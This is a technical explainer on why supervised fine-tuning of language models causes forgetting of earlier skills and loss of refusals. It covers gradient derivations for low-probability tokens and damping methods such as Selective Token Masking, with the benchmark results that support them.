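# Damping updates from low-probability tokens during fine-tuning to reduce forgetting and safety erosion

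## Supervised fine-tuning, forgetting and the loss of refusals

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, or piece, of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. People who want a model for a particular job, such as solving competition mathematics or estimating the nutrients in a meal, often train it again on examples of that job. They usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. SFT commonly makes the model better at the job but worse at other things it could do before. Several research groups trace much of this damage to the minority of tokens in the examples to which the model gave a very low probability, and have proposed ways of damping the updates that these tokens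 produce. Most of their evidence concerns general skills, and it is far less settled whether damping also preserves refusals.

### From tokens to updates

A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. During SFT, the token that the example response has at a given position is the target token, and p stands for the probability the model gives it. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the example response, written by a person, is "That would be Paris." A model that would itself have started with "The" might give probabilities like these, which are invented for illustration:

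| Token probability (p) | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target token** | That | would | be | Paris | . |
| Loss (−log p) | 3.91 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Token perplexity (1/p) | 50 | 1.67 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

The standard training objective, cross-entropy loss, is the sum of the third row:

L = −Σ log pₜ

where t runs over the positions in the response and the logarithm is natural. Here L comes to 4.58, and "That" alone accounts for 85% of it. The model already had the fact right, with 0.97 on "Paris". Almost all of the loss comes from a turn of phrase.

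Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. One training step moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ is the full set of weights and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. (Practical optimisers adjust the steps further, but the principle is the same.) A low-probability token tends to dominate the gradient as well as the loss, for reasons that the softmax function makes exact.

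Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and learning a compact correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, and the fine-tuned model uses W + BA. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, the correction has about 65,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W.

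### Measuring what the model forgets

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data. To measure it, researchers test the model before and after fine-tuning on benchmarks that the fine-tuning did not target. The simplest summary is the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use. Another is backward transfer (BWT), the average percentage change on the untrained tasks. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, define it as

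BWT = 1/(T − 1) × Σ (aᵢ after − aᵢ before) / aᵢ before

where T counts the target task together with the untrained ones, aᵢ is the score on task i, and the sum runs over the T − 1 untrained tasks. Negative values mean forgetting.

In one of their own runs, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Its score on the MATH competition problems fell from 31.4% to 23.3%, a relative change of −25.8%. On the ARC-Challenge science questions it fell from 78.2% to 59.1% (−24.3%), on the GSM8K school arithmetic problems from 72.6% to 18.5% (−74.5%), and on the BIRD database queries from 20.5% to 17.6% (−14.3%). The mean of the four changes is a BWT of about −34.7%. In percentage points, the average drop is only 21, so figures from papers that use different measures aren't directly comparable. GSM8K also accounts for more than half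 of the total decline. Even the score on the Python exercises fell, from 59.3% to 57.9%.

That run used LoRA. In the one direct comparison that Wu and colleagues report for ordinary SFT, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, despite its reputation for forgetting less. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, again with MBPP, BWT was −38.2% with LoRA and −31.9% with full fine-tuning.

A broader measurement came in October 2026. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models from which they came. Sixteen were public models that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics or coding, starting from Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The remaining three they trained themselves, by full fine-tuning, to estimate nutrients from English descriptions of meals. The gains on the target jobs were large.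 The average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 11.3% to 56.0%, and on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 20.1% to 55.5%. General capabilities fell by 33.2 percentage points on average, the mean of these eleven rows:

| Fine-tuned for | What the test scores | Before (%) | After (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | IFEval: checkable instructions on format, length and wording | 71.3 | 52.7 | 18.6 |
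| Mathematics | MathIF: such instructions attached to mathematics problems | 50.1 | 21.3 | 28.8 |
| Mathematics | MGSM: the word for "answer" in the right language | 90.6 | 50.2 | 40.4 |
| Coding | IFEval | 75.0 | 45.1 | 29.9 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBenchIF: exactly three comment lines in the code | 31.5 | 19.1 | 12.4 |
| Coding | SQuAD2.0: reading comprehension in English | 86.1 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Coding | FQuAD2.0: reading comprehension in French | 81.0 | 66.2 | 14.8 |
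| Coding | CoQA: questions within a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Coding | ACPBench: reasoning about actions and plans | 77.0 | 65.9 | 11.1 |
| Nutrition | Reply in the language of the query | 77.3 | 1.9 | 75.4 |
| Nutrition | Recognition that a query is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 76.2 |

The two nutrition rows raise the average drop considerably; without them it is 23.7 points. They come from three models trained for ten epochs (complete passes) on 40,000 English examples in a single format. Many of the other rows measure how well models follow instructions about form, and the MGSM row does not measure whether the mathematics is correct. But reading comprehension, conversation and planning also fell, by 11 to 34 points, so the models lost more than the ability to follow such instructions. I think a fair summary for models of this kind is a drop of somewhere above 20 points, with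 the largest losses in instruction following.

None of those eleven rows measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Tang and colleagues ran only one safety test, on models whose refusals had been deliberately removed by a method other than SFT.

### Measuring the loss of refusals

Safety erosion is the loss of refusals or other trained safety behaviour during later fine-tuning. It does not take harmful data: Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, observed it after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. To measure it, researchers put a fixed set of harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning, and a second language model judges the replies. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies:

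ASR = (requests whose reply the judge marks unsafe) / (all requests in the set)

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The refusal rate and the share of harmful replies need not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a harmful request without giving any harmful content. When Wu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the 500 harmful instructions in AdvBench, before any fine-tuning, the judge counted 98.46% of the replies as refusals and 0.96% as harmful, leaving about 0.6% that were neither.

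ASR depends heavily on the choice of requests. On another set, HarmBench, Tang and colleagues recorded an ASR of between 8.75% and 28% for seven unmodified Qwen and Gemma models. The models and judges differ, so the requests don't explain the whole gap between these figures and the AdvBench result, but a rate near zero on one set doesn't guarantee a similar rate on another. The informative measure is the change after fine-tuning on the same set of requests, scored by the same judge. Averaging across tasks can obscure that change. Chen and colleagues include two safety sets among their five untrained tasks, so a 50-point drop on one of them would lower the five-task average by only 10 points.

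### External and on-policy data

A model can be accurate on a subject and still assign low probabilities to many tokens in a good answer. The same content can be written in many ways, and a training example may differ from the model's usual output in wording, notation, layout or the order of steps in a proof. This also applies to examples written by another language model.

On-policy data are responses that the model in training has itself generated. Here improbable tokens are rare by construction. At the default sampling setting the model draws each token with the probability it assigns, so it would open with "That" in about 2 answers out of 100, whereas a person might do so every time. Improbable tokens do still occur on-policy, but mostly at positions where the model spreads its probability over many options and each option has a small share. Entropy measures this spread:

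H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

where v runs over the vocabulary and P(v) is the probability of token v at that position. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours a few tokens.

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) plotted token probability against entropy for on-policy data and external SFT data. The on-policy tokens had either high probability or high entropy. The external data also contained a prominent cluster of tokens with low probability and low entropy, where the model strongly favours one token but the target is another. They call these tokens confident conflicts. Their example is a picture of a "ball" that the training example labels a "truncated icosahedron". The word "That" in the answer about Paris would be a simpler example.

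Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution by perplexity, the exponential of a response's average loss per token. For Llama 3 8B, the reference solutions to MBPP averaged 4.83, against 1.16 for solutions the model had generated. For MATH the averages were 2.45 and 1.34. The procedure exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because they sampled at a setting that favours probable tokens, typically drew 32 answers per problem, discarded the wrong ones and kept the answer with the lowest perplexity. Fine-tuning on the reference MBPP solutions caused substantial forgetting, with a BWT of −34.7%, whereas fine-tuning on the self-generated solutions gave +3.1%.

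Reinforcement learning, which has the model generate answers and rewards the good ones, uses on-policy data throughout and seems to cause little forgetting. Tang and colleagues found an average change of −0.2 points on IFEval across eleven models trained this way, although these models started from lower scores than the ones in the table above and so had less room to fall. Chen and colleagues compared the methods directly on Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion weights, and they attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its on-policy data. But they also found that SFT on correct answers the model had generated once, before training began, caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. Generating fresh answers at the start of each epoch reduced the forgetting substantially. The answers generated before training should contain few improbable tokens,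 at least at first, so improbable tokens are unlikely to be the whole cause of forgetting.

### The case for damping

The central claim is that improbable target tokens produce the largest updates and that these updates disturb weights on which other abilities depend, so reducing them will preserve those abilities with little effect on how well the model learns the new task. Damping here means any rule that reduces these updates, and there are three kinds. Masking sets a token's loss to zero. The method of Wu and colleagues drops every token whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, so "That", with a perplexity of 50, would produce no update and the model would learn from the other four tokens. Token-wise clipping limits how far training may move the probability of one token. Under the method in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), "That" would stop producing updates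 once its probability had risen from 0.02 to about 0.026, until the method next refreshed its reference copy of the model. Rescaling multiplies each token's loss by a weight that depends on the model's own prediction. If the weight is the token's probability p, the loss on "That" shrinks to a fiftieth; Diao and colleagues use entropy instead. All three carry a risk, since an improbable token may be exactly what the example is meant to teach. *InfoSFT* (2026) therefore treats the choice of weights as a trade-off between learning such tokens and keeping old abilities. All three also act only on the fine-tuning examples. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) points out that masking and entropy weighting do not constrain the model's behaviour on other prompts, which include harmful requests.

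## Why an improbable target token produces a large update

In the answer about Paris, "That" dominates the update because of how the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. A short derivation shows how large a gradient each token produces at the logits. Whether the update does any harm also depends on which way it moves the weights that other answers share.

### The gradient at the logits

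Write z(v) for the logit of vocabulary item v, and y for the target token. The softmax function gives each item the probability

P(v) = exp z(v) / Σ exp z(u)

where u runs over the vocabulary, and the token probability p is P(y). Taking logarithms splits the loss on one token into two terms:

−log p = −z(y) + log Σ exp z(u)

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z(v) is P(v). The first term contributes −1, and only at the target. The gradient of the loss therefore has these components:

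- for the target token, p − 1
- for every other token v, P(v)

Gradient descent pushes the target token's logit up with strength 1 − p, where p is the target's probability, and pushes every other token's logit down with a strength equal to that token's probability. Suppose the target is "That", and the model gives "That" a probability of 0.02 and "The" a probability of 0.90. The update pushes "That" up with strength 0.98 and "The" down with strength 0.90, and the other 0.08 of downward push is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The upward and downward pushes always balance because the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p.

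The overall size of this gradient is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared components:

‖g‖ = √[(1 − p)² + Σ P(v)²]

where the sum now runs over the rivals only. That sum is largest when a single rival holds all the remaining probability, and smallest when the N − 1 rivals share it equally. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, use this to prove

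√(N/(N − 1)) × (1 − p) ≤ ‖g‖ ≤ √2 × (1 − p)

With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the factor on the left is practically 1. The norm therefore lies between 1 − p and √2(1 − p), so it never exceeds √2, however improbable the target.

Unlike 1 − p, the loss has no upper limit. When p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while 1 − p rises by only 1%. A very improbable token's share of the loss therefore overstates its pull. "That" accounts for 85% of the loss on the answer about Paris but for 64% of the sum of 1 − p. A token at 0.0001 pulls only about 5% harder than one at 0.05. Relative differences are larger among probable tokens, where a token at 0.99 pulls a fifth as hard as one at 0.95.

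### Three positions and a 100-token response

These three positions show how the norm behaves:

| Position | Target | Rivals | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model strongly favours the target | 0.95 | one at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| The model is undecided | 0.01 | 99 at 0.01 each | 4.61 | 0.995 |
| The model strongly favours another token | 0.01 | one at 0.98 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

Both improbable targets produce far larger gradients than the probable one, by factors of about 14 and 20. Their losses are identical because the loss depends only on p, but the gradient is 40% larger where a single other token has nearly all the probability, which Diao and colleagues call a confident conflict. They attribute the damage from such tokens to very large gradients and describe the gradients at uncertain positions as smaller. At the logits, though, the gradient sizes for two tokens with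 the same p cannot differ by more than a factor of √2. If confident conflicts do much more harm than equally improbable tokens at uncertain positions, most of the difference must come from the direction of the update. At a confident conflict, the update mainly lowers the logit of the token the model would have produced, whereas at an uncertain position it spreads the decrease over many tokens.

*LARK* (2026), a method for choosing which worked solutions to train a model on, uses the same quantity, the sum of squared rival probabilities, as a reason to select an example. It calls this quantity wrong-token concentration and selects solutions with low target probabilities and high concentration, on the reasoning that the model is wrong there in a structured way and a local correction will help. *LARK* and Diao and colleagues could both be right about the same token, because *LARK* addresses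 how much the model learns from an example and Diao and colleagues address what it loses.

The gradient for a whole response is the sum of many such gradients. If a response has 100 tokens, with 76 at p = 0.95 and 24 at p = 0.05, the sum of 1 − p is 76 × 0.05 = 3.8 for the probable tokens and 24 × 0.95 = 22.8 for the improbable ones. The 24 improbable tokens therefore supply 86% of the total.

That figure adds up the gradients' sizes and ignores their directions. If every gradient pointed the same way, the improbable group's combined gradient would be six times as long as the probable group's. If they were all at right angles to one another, Pythagoras' theorem would give lengths of √24 × 0.95 = 4.65 and √76 × 0.05 = 0.44, a ratio of almost eleven. But if the probable tokens' gradients all pointed the same way while the improbable tokens' gradients were at right angles to one another, the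 improbable group's length would be 4.65 and the probable group's 3.8, which are fairly close. So the improbable tokens usually dominate, but by how much depends on how closely the gradients within each group align.

### From logits to shared weights

A model does not store its logits. It computes them afresh at each position from weights that it uses for every prompt, so a change made for the sake of "That" also alters answers on unrelated subjects. The gradient with respect to the weights is

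∇L = Jᵀg

where g is the logit gradient and the matrix J records how much each logit changes when each weight changes. A large g tends to give a large ∇L, but J can stretch or shrink it.

Yang and colleagues bound that stretching. They show that, for the activations (the intermediate values) at any layer, the size of the gradient from one token lies between C(1 − p) and √2 × D(1 − p), leaving aside a factor close to 1 and the weight that the training method puts on the token. C is the product, over all the later layers, of the least amount by which each can stretch a gradient on its way back, and D is the product of the greatest amounts. If each of 30 layers could stretch a gradient by anything from 0.9 to 1.1 times, D would be about 400 times C, and the bounds would allow a probable token to produce a larger gradient than an improbable one. The lower bound is also weak because the last layer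 of a language model expands a few thousand activations into a much larger vocabulary, so some logit gradients must vanish on the way back, and no positive C holds for all of them. Better evidence comes from a seven-billion-weight model, in which Yang and colleagues found that the gradient norm over all the weights was roughly proportional to 1 − p.

The effect on another answer follows from calculus. Let g₁ be the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the loss on a training token, and g₂ the gradient of the loss on some other answer to some other prompt. After one step at learning rate η, the loss on the other answer changes by approximately

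−η (g₁ · g₂) = −η ‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, the other answer improves. If they oppose each other, it gets worse, and if they are at right angles, nothing happens to first order. Size multiplies the effect, while direction determines its sign and can cancel it altogether. A gradient of length 0.07 with a cosine of −0.9 does more than twice the damage of one of length 1.39 with a cosine of −0.02.

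The length of g₂ also matters. It depends on the same softmax derivative, so g₂ is short when the model is already nearly certain of the other answer. Other things being equal, a token with probability 0.99 on the other prompt has a gradient a tenth as long as one with probability 0.90. High-probability behaviour therefore has some protection at first, which weakens as its probability falls.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed this kind of analysis for language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies it to models that refuse harmless requests, writes the change in the log-probabilities for a prompt x′ after one step on an example (x, y) as

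Δ log π(· | x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y) + a remainder of order η²

G is the logit gradient derived above. K measures how much the weights that determine the logits for x also determine those for x′, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. An improbable token makes G large, but if K is close to zero for some prompt x′, the answer to x′ barely changes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the formula to SFT, where each response token contributes its own G. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyzes only the first response token, because earlier work found that this token largely determines whether a model refuses.

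The formula is accurate for one small step, but fine-tuning takes tens to thousands of steps, during which p, J and all the angles change. The formula therefore explains how interference arises but does not predict how much a model forgets by the end.

It also shows what damping can and cannot alter. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) trains web-browsing agents by SFT with an extra term, called an anchor, that ties the model to a reference copy. The gradient at each position is then

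[a − b(1 − q/p)] × g

where q is the reference copy's probability for the target token, and a and b are the strengths of imitation and anchor at that position. At the start p equals q and the anchor has no effect. Once p has risen above q, the bracket shrinks. The bracket is a single number, so it changes the length of that token's gradient at the logits and can reverse it, but it never turns it towards a different set of tokens. Masking a token or giving its loss a fixed weight has the same limitation. Damping changes the direction of the whole update only by changing how much each token contributes to the sum.

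### Adam and relative token weights

Most fine-tuning uses Adam, or its close variant AdamW, in place of the plain rule θ ← θ − η∇L. For each weight Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average s of their squares. It then changes the weight by

−η m / (√s + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the entire loss by ten makes m ten times larger, but it does the same to √s, and the step stays almost the same. Multiplying the loss on only some of the tokens changes the mixture of gradients in m, and no division by √s restores the old mixture.

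Suppose a damping rule cuts the loss on the 24 improbable tokens in the 100-token response to a twentieth. Their part of the sum of 1 − p falls from 22.8 to 1.14, which reduces the total from 26.6 to 4.9 and their share of it from 86% to 23%. Under the plain update rule, the steps would change direction and become much shorter. Adam undoes most of the shortening once its averages have adjusted, so the model moves about as far as before, but mostly in the direction set by the probable tokens' gradients. Lowering the learning rate would not have the same effect, because it shortens the steps without changing how much each group of tokens contributes relative to the other.

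Under Adam, a batch with unusually many improbable tokens still produces a longer step than neighbouring batches, because at common settings m averages over roughly ten steps and s over roughly a thousand.

On its first step, Adam moves every weight by the same distance η, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, so a token can influence only the direction of each move. In a toy model, suppose the improbable and probable tokens' contributions to each weight's gradient are independent and normally distributed, with typical sizes in the 4.65 to 0.44 ratio worked out above. The gradient then has the same sign as the improbable tokens' contribution at 97% of the weights, and the same sign as the probable tokens' contribution at 53%, little better than chance.

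### The same imbalance in reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question (eight in their case) and scores them. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative advantage. The update at the logits is the SFT update multiplied by a weight that is usually close to the advantage.

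They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. They sorted the tokens into four probability bands, took a single training step, and recorded how each token's probability changed, averaging over ten batches. A step on only the tokens below 0.25 produced nearly the same pattern of changes as a step on all of them, while a step on only the tokens above 0.75 produced a very different pattern. The probabilities of the probable tokens even changed more after a step on only the improbable tokens than after a step on the probable tokens themselves.

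Much of that movement was in the wrong direction. Every token with a positive advantage should become more probable after the step, but the higher a token's starting probability, the less often this happened. Among tokens that started above 0.75, slightly under half became more probable.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α), so a token near p = 0 keeps a fraction 1 − α of its advantage and a token near p = 1 keeps all of it. Low-Probability Token Isolation (Lopti) splits each batch at p = 0.5, updates on the improbable tokens, and then updates on the probable ones with freshly computed gradients. If the first update wrongly lowered a probable token's probability, that token's 1 − p has grown, so its gradient is larger in the second update. Both remedies reduced movement in the wrong direction in the one-step test.

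They also improved the trained models. With GRPO on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 35.9% higher in relative terms with Advantage Reweighting, 38.5% higher with Lopti and 46.2% higher with both. The table gives average accuracy for other runs, including some with REINFORCE++, a related method that normalises rewards across the whole batch:

| Training run | Unmodified (%) | Advantage Reweighting (%) | Lopti (%) | Both (%) |
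|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 3B model, REINFORCE++ | 23 | 34 | 29 | 41 |
| Puzzles, 7B model, REINFORCE++ | 56 | 67 | 72 | 79 |
| Mathematics (10,000 problems), 7B model, GRPO | 39.0 | 40.0 | 39.6 | – |
| Mathematics (57,000 problems), 7B model, GRPO | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.7 | – |

The gains on mathematics are only about a point, and using both remedies together did not improve them further. Yang and colleagues ran every experiment with the same random seed, so a one-point difference could be chance. The puzzle gains are too large to dismiss as chance, but they are surprising given how mild the reweighting is. At the recommended α of 0.3, a token with probability 0.05 keeps 71.5% of its weight and one with probability 0.95 keeps 98.5%. In the 100-token response, that would lower the improbable tokens' share from 86% to 81%. Settings outside a narrow range could do worse than unmodified GRPO.

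Two further experiments support their explanation. Masking the probable tokens made GRPO much worse, so the small gradients of those tokens matter. Reversing Lopti's order, so that the probable tokens were updated first, made it worse than unmodified GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth epoch. If the benefit came merely from splitting the batch, the order should not matter. Each training step took 40 to 45% longer with Lopti.

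This evidence bears only indirectly on forgetting. The one-step test used the plain update rule, but the full runs used AdamW, which could change how often probable tokens move the wrong way. All the accuracy tests measured the skill being trained, and none measured an older one. Reinforcement learning also seems to cause little forgetting (Tang et al.; Chen et al.), even though improbable tokens dominated its updates in these experiments, so their dominance alone is not enough to make a model forget. On-policy data contain few confident conflicts, and Yang et al. used a learning rate of 1e-6, which keeps every step small. Either could explain why large relative gradients do less damage in reinforcement learning than in SFT.

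### Easy tokens and the optimisation budget

A position paper from February 2026 appears to make the opposite claim. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, hold that easy tokens use up the "optimization budget" before the model can learn the rarer tokens on which correct reasoning depends. They call this gradient starvation and express it as an inequality:

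E[‖∇L‖ given an easy token] ≫ E[‖∇L‖ given a hard token]

If "easy" means that the model already gives the token a high probability, the inequality is wrong at the logits, because it compares averages per token and a token at 0.95 has a far smaller gradient than one at 0.05. The argument given for it is that syntax and stock phrases occur orders of magnitude more often than the words the reasoning depends on, but frequency affects totals rather than per-token averages. For tokens at 0.95 to match the summed 1 − p of tokens at 0.05, they would have to outnumber them by 19 to 1, and in the 100-token response the ratio is about 3 to 1. Once the easy tokens reach 0.99, the required ratio rises to 95 to 1, so fitting them makes it harder for them to dominate. Easy tokens could still dominate at a lower ratio if their gradients pointed in similar directions and those of the hard tokens did not.

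The original theory of gradient starvation doesn't support the inequality either. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of infrequent ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network that has learned one feature quickly already classifies the examples containing it correctly. Those examples then produce almost no gradient, so the network has little gradient from which to learn their other features. One demonstration trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane. After a slight shift that made a straight line sufficient to separate the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal position. Switching to Adam did not help. Starvation in this sense happens because well-fitted examples have small gradients, which agrees with the softmax derivative.

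The position paper is consistent with that derivative if "easy" means quick to learn. A token can be improbable at first and still be learned quickly, for example if it belongs to a phrase that recurs throughout the examples. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the relevant measurements for the position paper's "imitation anchors" in *Training-Trajectory-Aware Token Selection*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 200 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model when it appeared. The loss fell steadily, but accuracy dropped sharply over the first several steps and then only partly recovered. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions fell from 71.5% before training to 63.1% after it.

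Shen, Hu and colleagues define anchors as the tokens that became more probable between the start of training and the point of lowest accuracy. Early in training, the anchors' combined gradient was up to 17 times as large as that of all the other tokens, and the cosine between the two gradients was about −0.4 to −0.5. By the time accuracy reached its lowest point, the ratio had fallen to about 2. They also took single training steps on the anchors alone, from successive points in the run. While the loss on the anchors was still high, one step greatly increased the loss on the other tokens, but the effect faded as the model learned the anchors. Masking the anchors throughout training raised the AIME average to 77.3%, and training on only the anchors lowered it to 28.1%.

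The two claims are mostly about different things. The softmax derivative gives a token's pull at one moment, based on its current probability. The budget claim, in its defensible form, is about which tokens take up the early part of training, and these pull hard because the model has not yet learned them. But the practical advice does conflict. Shen, Qin and colleagues recommend weights that reduce the contribution of easy tokens. If a rule identifies those tokens by their high current probability, it raises the improbable tokens' share above 86%, whereas damping lowers it. They aim to improve reasoning rather than preserve other skills, but a developer who wants both cannot follow both rules.

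The anchor experiments also show how much direction matters. Shen, Hu and colleagues divided the anchors and the other tokens into halves by the original model's confidence. Training on the less confident anchors raised the loss on the less confident half of the other tokens by 166%. Training on the more confident anchors, which should have smaller gradients at the outset, raised it by 513%. The order was reversed on the more confident half of the other tokens, where the less confident anchors raised the loss by 31% and the more confident ones by 23%. The original model's confidence did not cleanly separate anchors from other tokens, and in this setting a low starting probability was a poor guide to which tokens would do the damage. When the researchers masked the 20% of tokens to which the original model gave the lowest probability, accuracy still collapsed early in training, and the final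 model was far worse than with the anchors masked. Masking the 20% with the highest probability also failed.

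## Masking improbable tokens

When Shen, Hu and colleagues masked the least probable fifth of the tokens, the model still lost much of the mathematical skill they were training. Wu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) used nearly the same rule, which they call Selective Token Masking (STM), on shorter examples and got a much better result. In their four main runs, plain SFT lowered scores on untrained tasks by 14 to 38% on average, while the largest average decline with STM was 3%.

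### How Selective Token Masking works

STM adds one step before ordinary fine-tuning. The original model reads each training example once, including the reference response, and assigns a probability to every target token. STM then masks every token whose perplexity exceeds 2.5, which means every token with p below 0.4. Training then minimises

L = −Σ mₜ log pₜ

where mₜ is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other. The values of mₜ come from the original model and stay the same throughout training, while pₜ changes as the model learns. Masked tokens remain in the text the model reads, so it still learns to predict what follows them.

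STM would mask all 24 improbable tokens in the 100-token response, reducing the sum of 1 − p from 26.6 to 3.8. On the actual training sets, STM masks roughly 20 to 24% of tokens.

Wu and colleagues chose the threshold by experiment rather than deriving it from theory. They tried several values, and 2.5 worked best on the same benchmarks they used for the main comparison. They later applied it unchanged to two other models.

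### Masked, self-generated and rephrased examples

The main experiments fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with LoRA, either on the Python exercises in MBPP or on the competition problems in MATH. The untrained tasks were GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, BIRD and whichever of MBPP and MATH the model had not trained on. Wu and colleagues also report target improvement (TI), the percentage change in the score on the trained task:

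TI = (a after − a before) / a before

They compared STM with two ways of replacing the reference answers. One was to use the model's own correct solutions, selected for low perplexity. The other was rephrasing, in which the model receives the question and the reference answer and restates the answer in its own words. Each cell gives BWT and then TI, both in per cent:

| Training data | Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | Gemma 2 2B, MATH | Llama 3 8B, MBPP | Llama 3 8B, MATH |
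|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers, plain SFT | −38.19 / −21.76 | −36.68 / −22.78 | −34.71 / −2.23 | −14.12 / −17.83 |
| Self-generated answers | −8.10 / 5.70 | −1.73 / 9.06 | 3.09 / 1.55 | 0.31 / 9.55 |
| Rephrased answers | −3.23 / −4.69 | −14.06 / −28.83 | −5.32 / −9.58 | −1.09 / 4.78 |
| Reference answers, STM | 0.42 / 0.00 | −2.93 / 7.83 | −0.16 / 3.20 | −0.30 / 6.37 |

STM preserved untrained skills about as well as self-generated data, and preparing the data took far less time. The MBPP data for Llama took 16.8 GPU hours with self-generation, 37 minutes with rephrasing and 4.5 minutes with STM. For MATH, self-generation took at least two days and STM took seven or eight minutes. Self-generation also loses examples, because Llama produced a usable solution for only 213 of the 374 MBPP training problems. But self-generation gave a higher TI than STM in three of the four runs,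 so a developer who can verify answers automatically and has enough computing power may still prefer it.

Plain SFT made every model worse at the task it was trained on, by about a fifth in three of the four runs. It is a poor baseline because a developer would not release such a model, and skipping fine-tuning would give better results on both measures.

Another experiment separates the effect of improbable wording from that of wrong content. Wu and colleagues trained Llama on MBPP solutions that it had generated itself and that were all incorrect. Its MBPP score fell from 59.3% to 56.1%, but GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.0% and ARC-Challenge from 78.2% to 80.2%. Plain SFT on correct reference solutions had lowered GSM8K to 18.5% and ARC-Challenge to 59.1%. The correctness of the training answers therefore mattered much less for old skills than their probability under the model.

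STM also helped with instruction following and training in stages. Llama's IFEval score fell from 73.7% to 68.8% after plain SFT on MBPP but was 73.8% after STM, although Gemma improved under both methods. When Llama trained with STM on MATH and then on MBPP, its MATH score fell only from 33.4% to 33.2% in the second stage. Plain SFT on MBPP barely changed refusals, so the refusal test provides little evidence about STM.

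### Which masked tokens matter

If STM works because it removes improbable tokens, then masking other tokens should not help. Wu and colleagues tested this on MBPP with masks over a random quarter of the tokens and over the most probable quarter. They also varied the threshold on Gemma 2 2B:

| Tokens masked | Share of tokens | Gemma BWT (%) | Gemma TI (%) | Llama BWT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −38.2 | −25.2 | −34.7 |
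| Perplexity above 1,000 | 6.26% | −2.9 | −11.4 | – |
| Perplexity above 25 | 12.34% | −2.5 | −8.8 | – |
| Perplexity above 10 | 15.1% | −0.7 | −10.4 | – |
| Perplexity above 2.5 | about 24% | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Perplexity above 1.5 | 26.1% | −0.3 | −0.5 | – |
| Random | 25% | −8.6 | −15.6 | −40.4 |
| Most probable | 25% | −7.9 | −18.7 | −33.0 |

On Gemma, a random mask achieved more than three quarters of STM's reduction in forgetting. Much of STM's benefit on that model therefore did not depend on which tokens it masked. On Llama, a random mask did not reduce forgetting at all.

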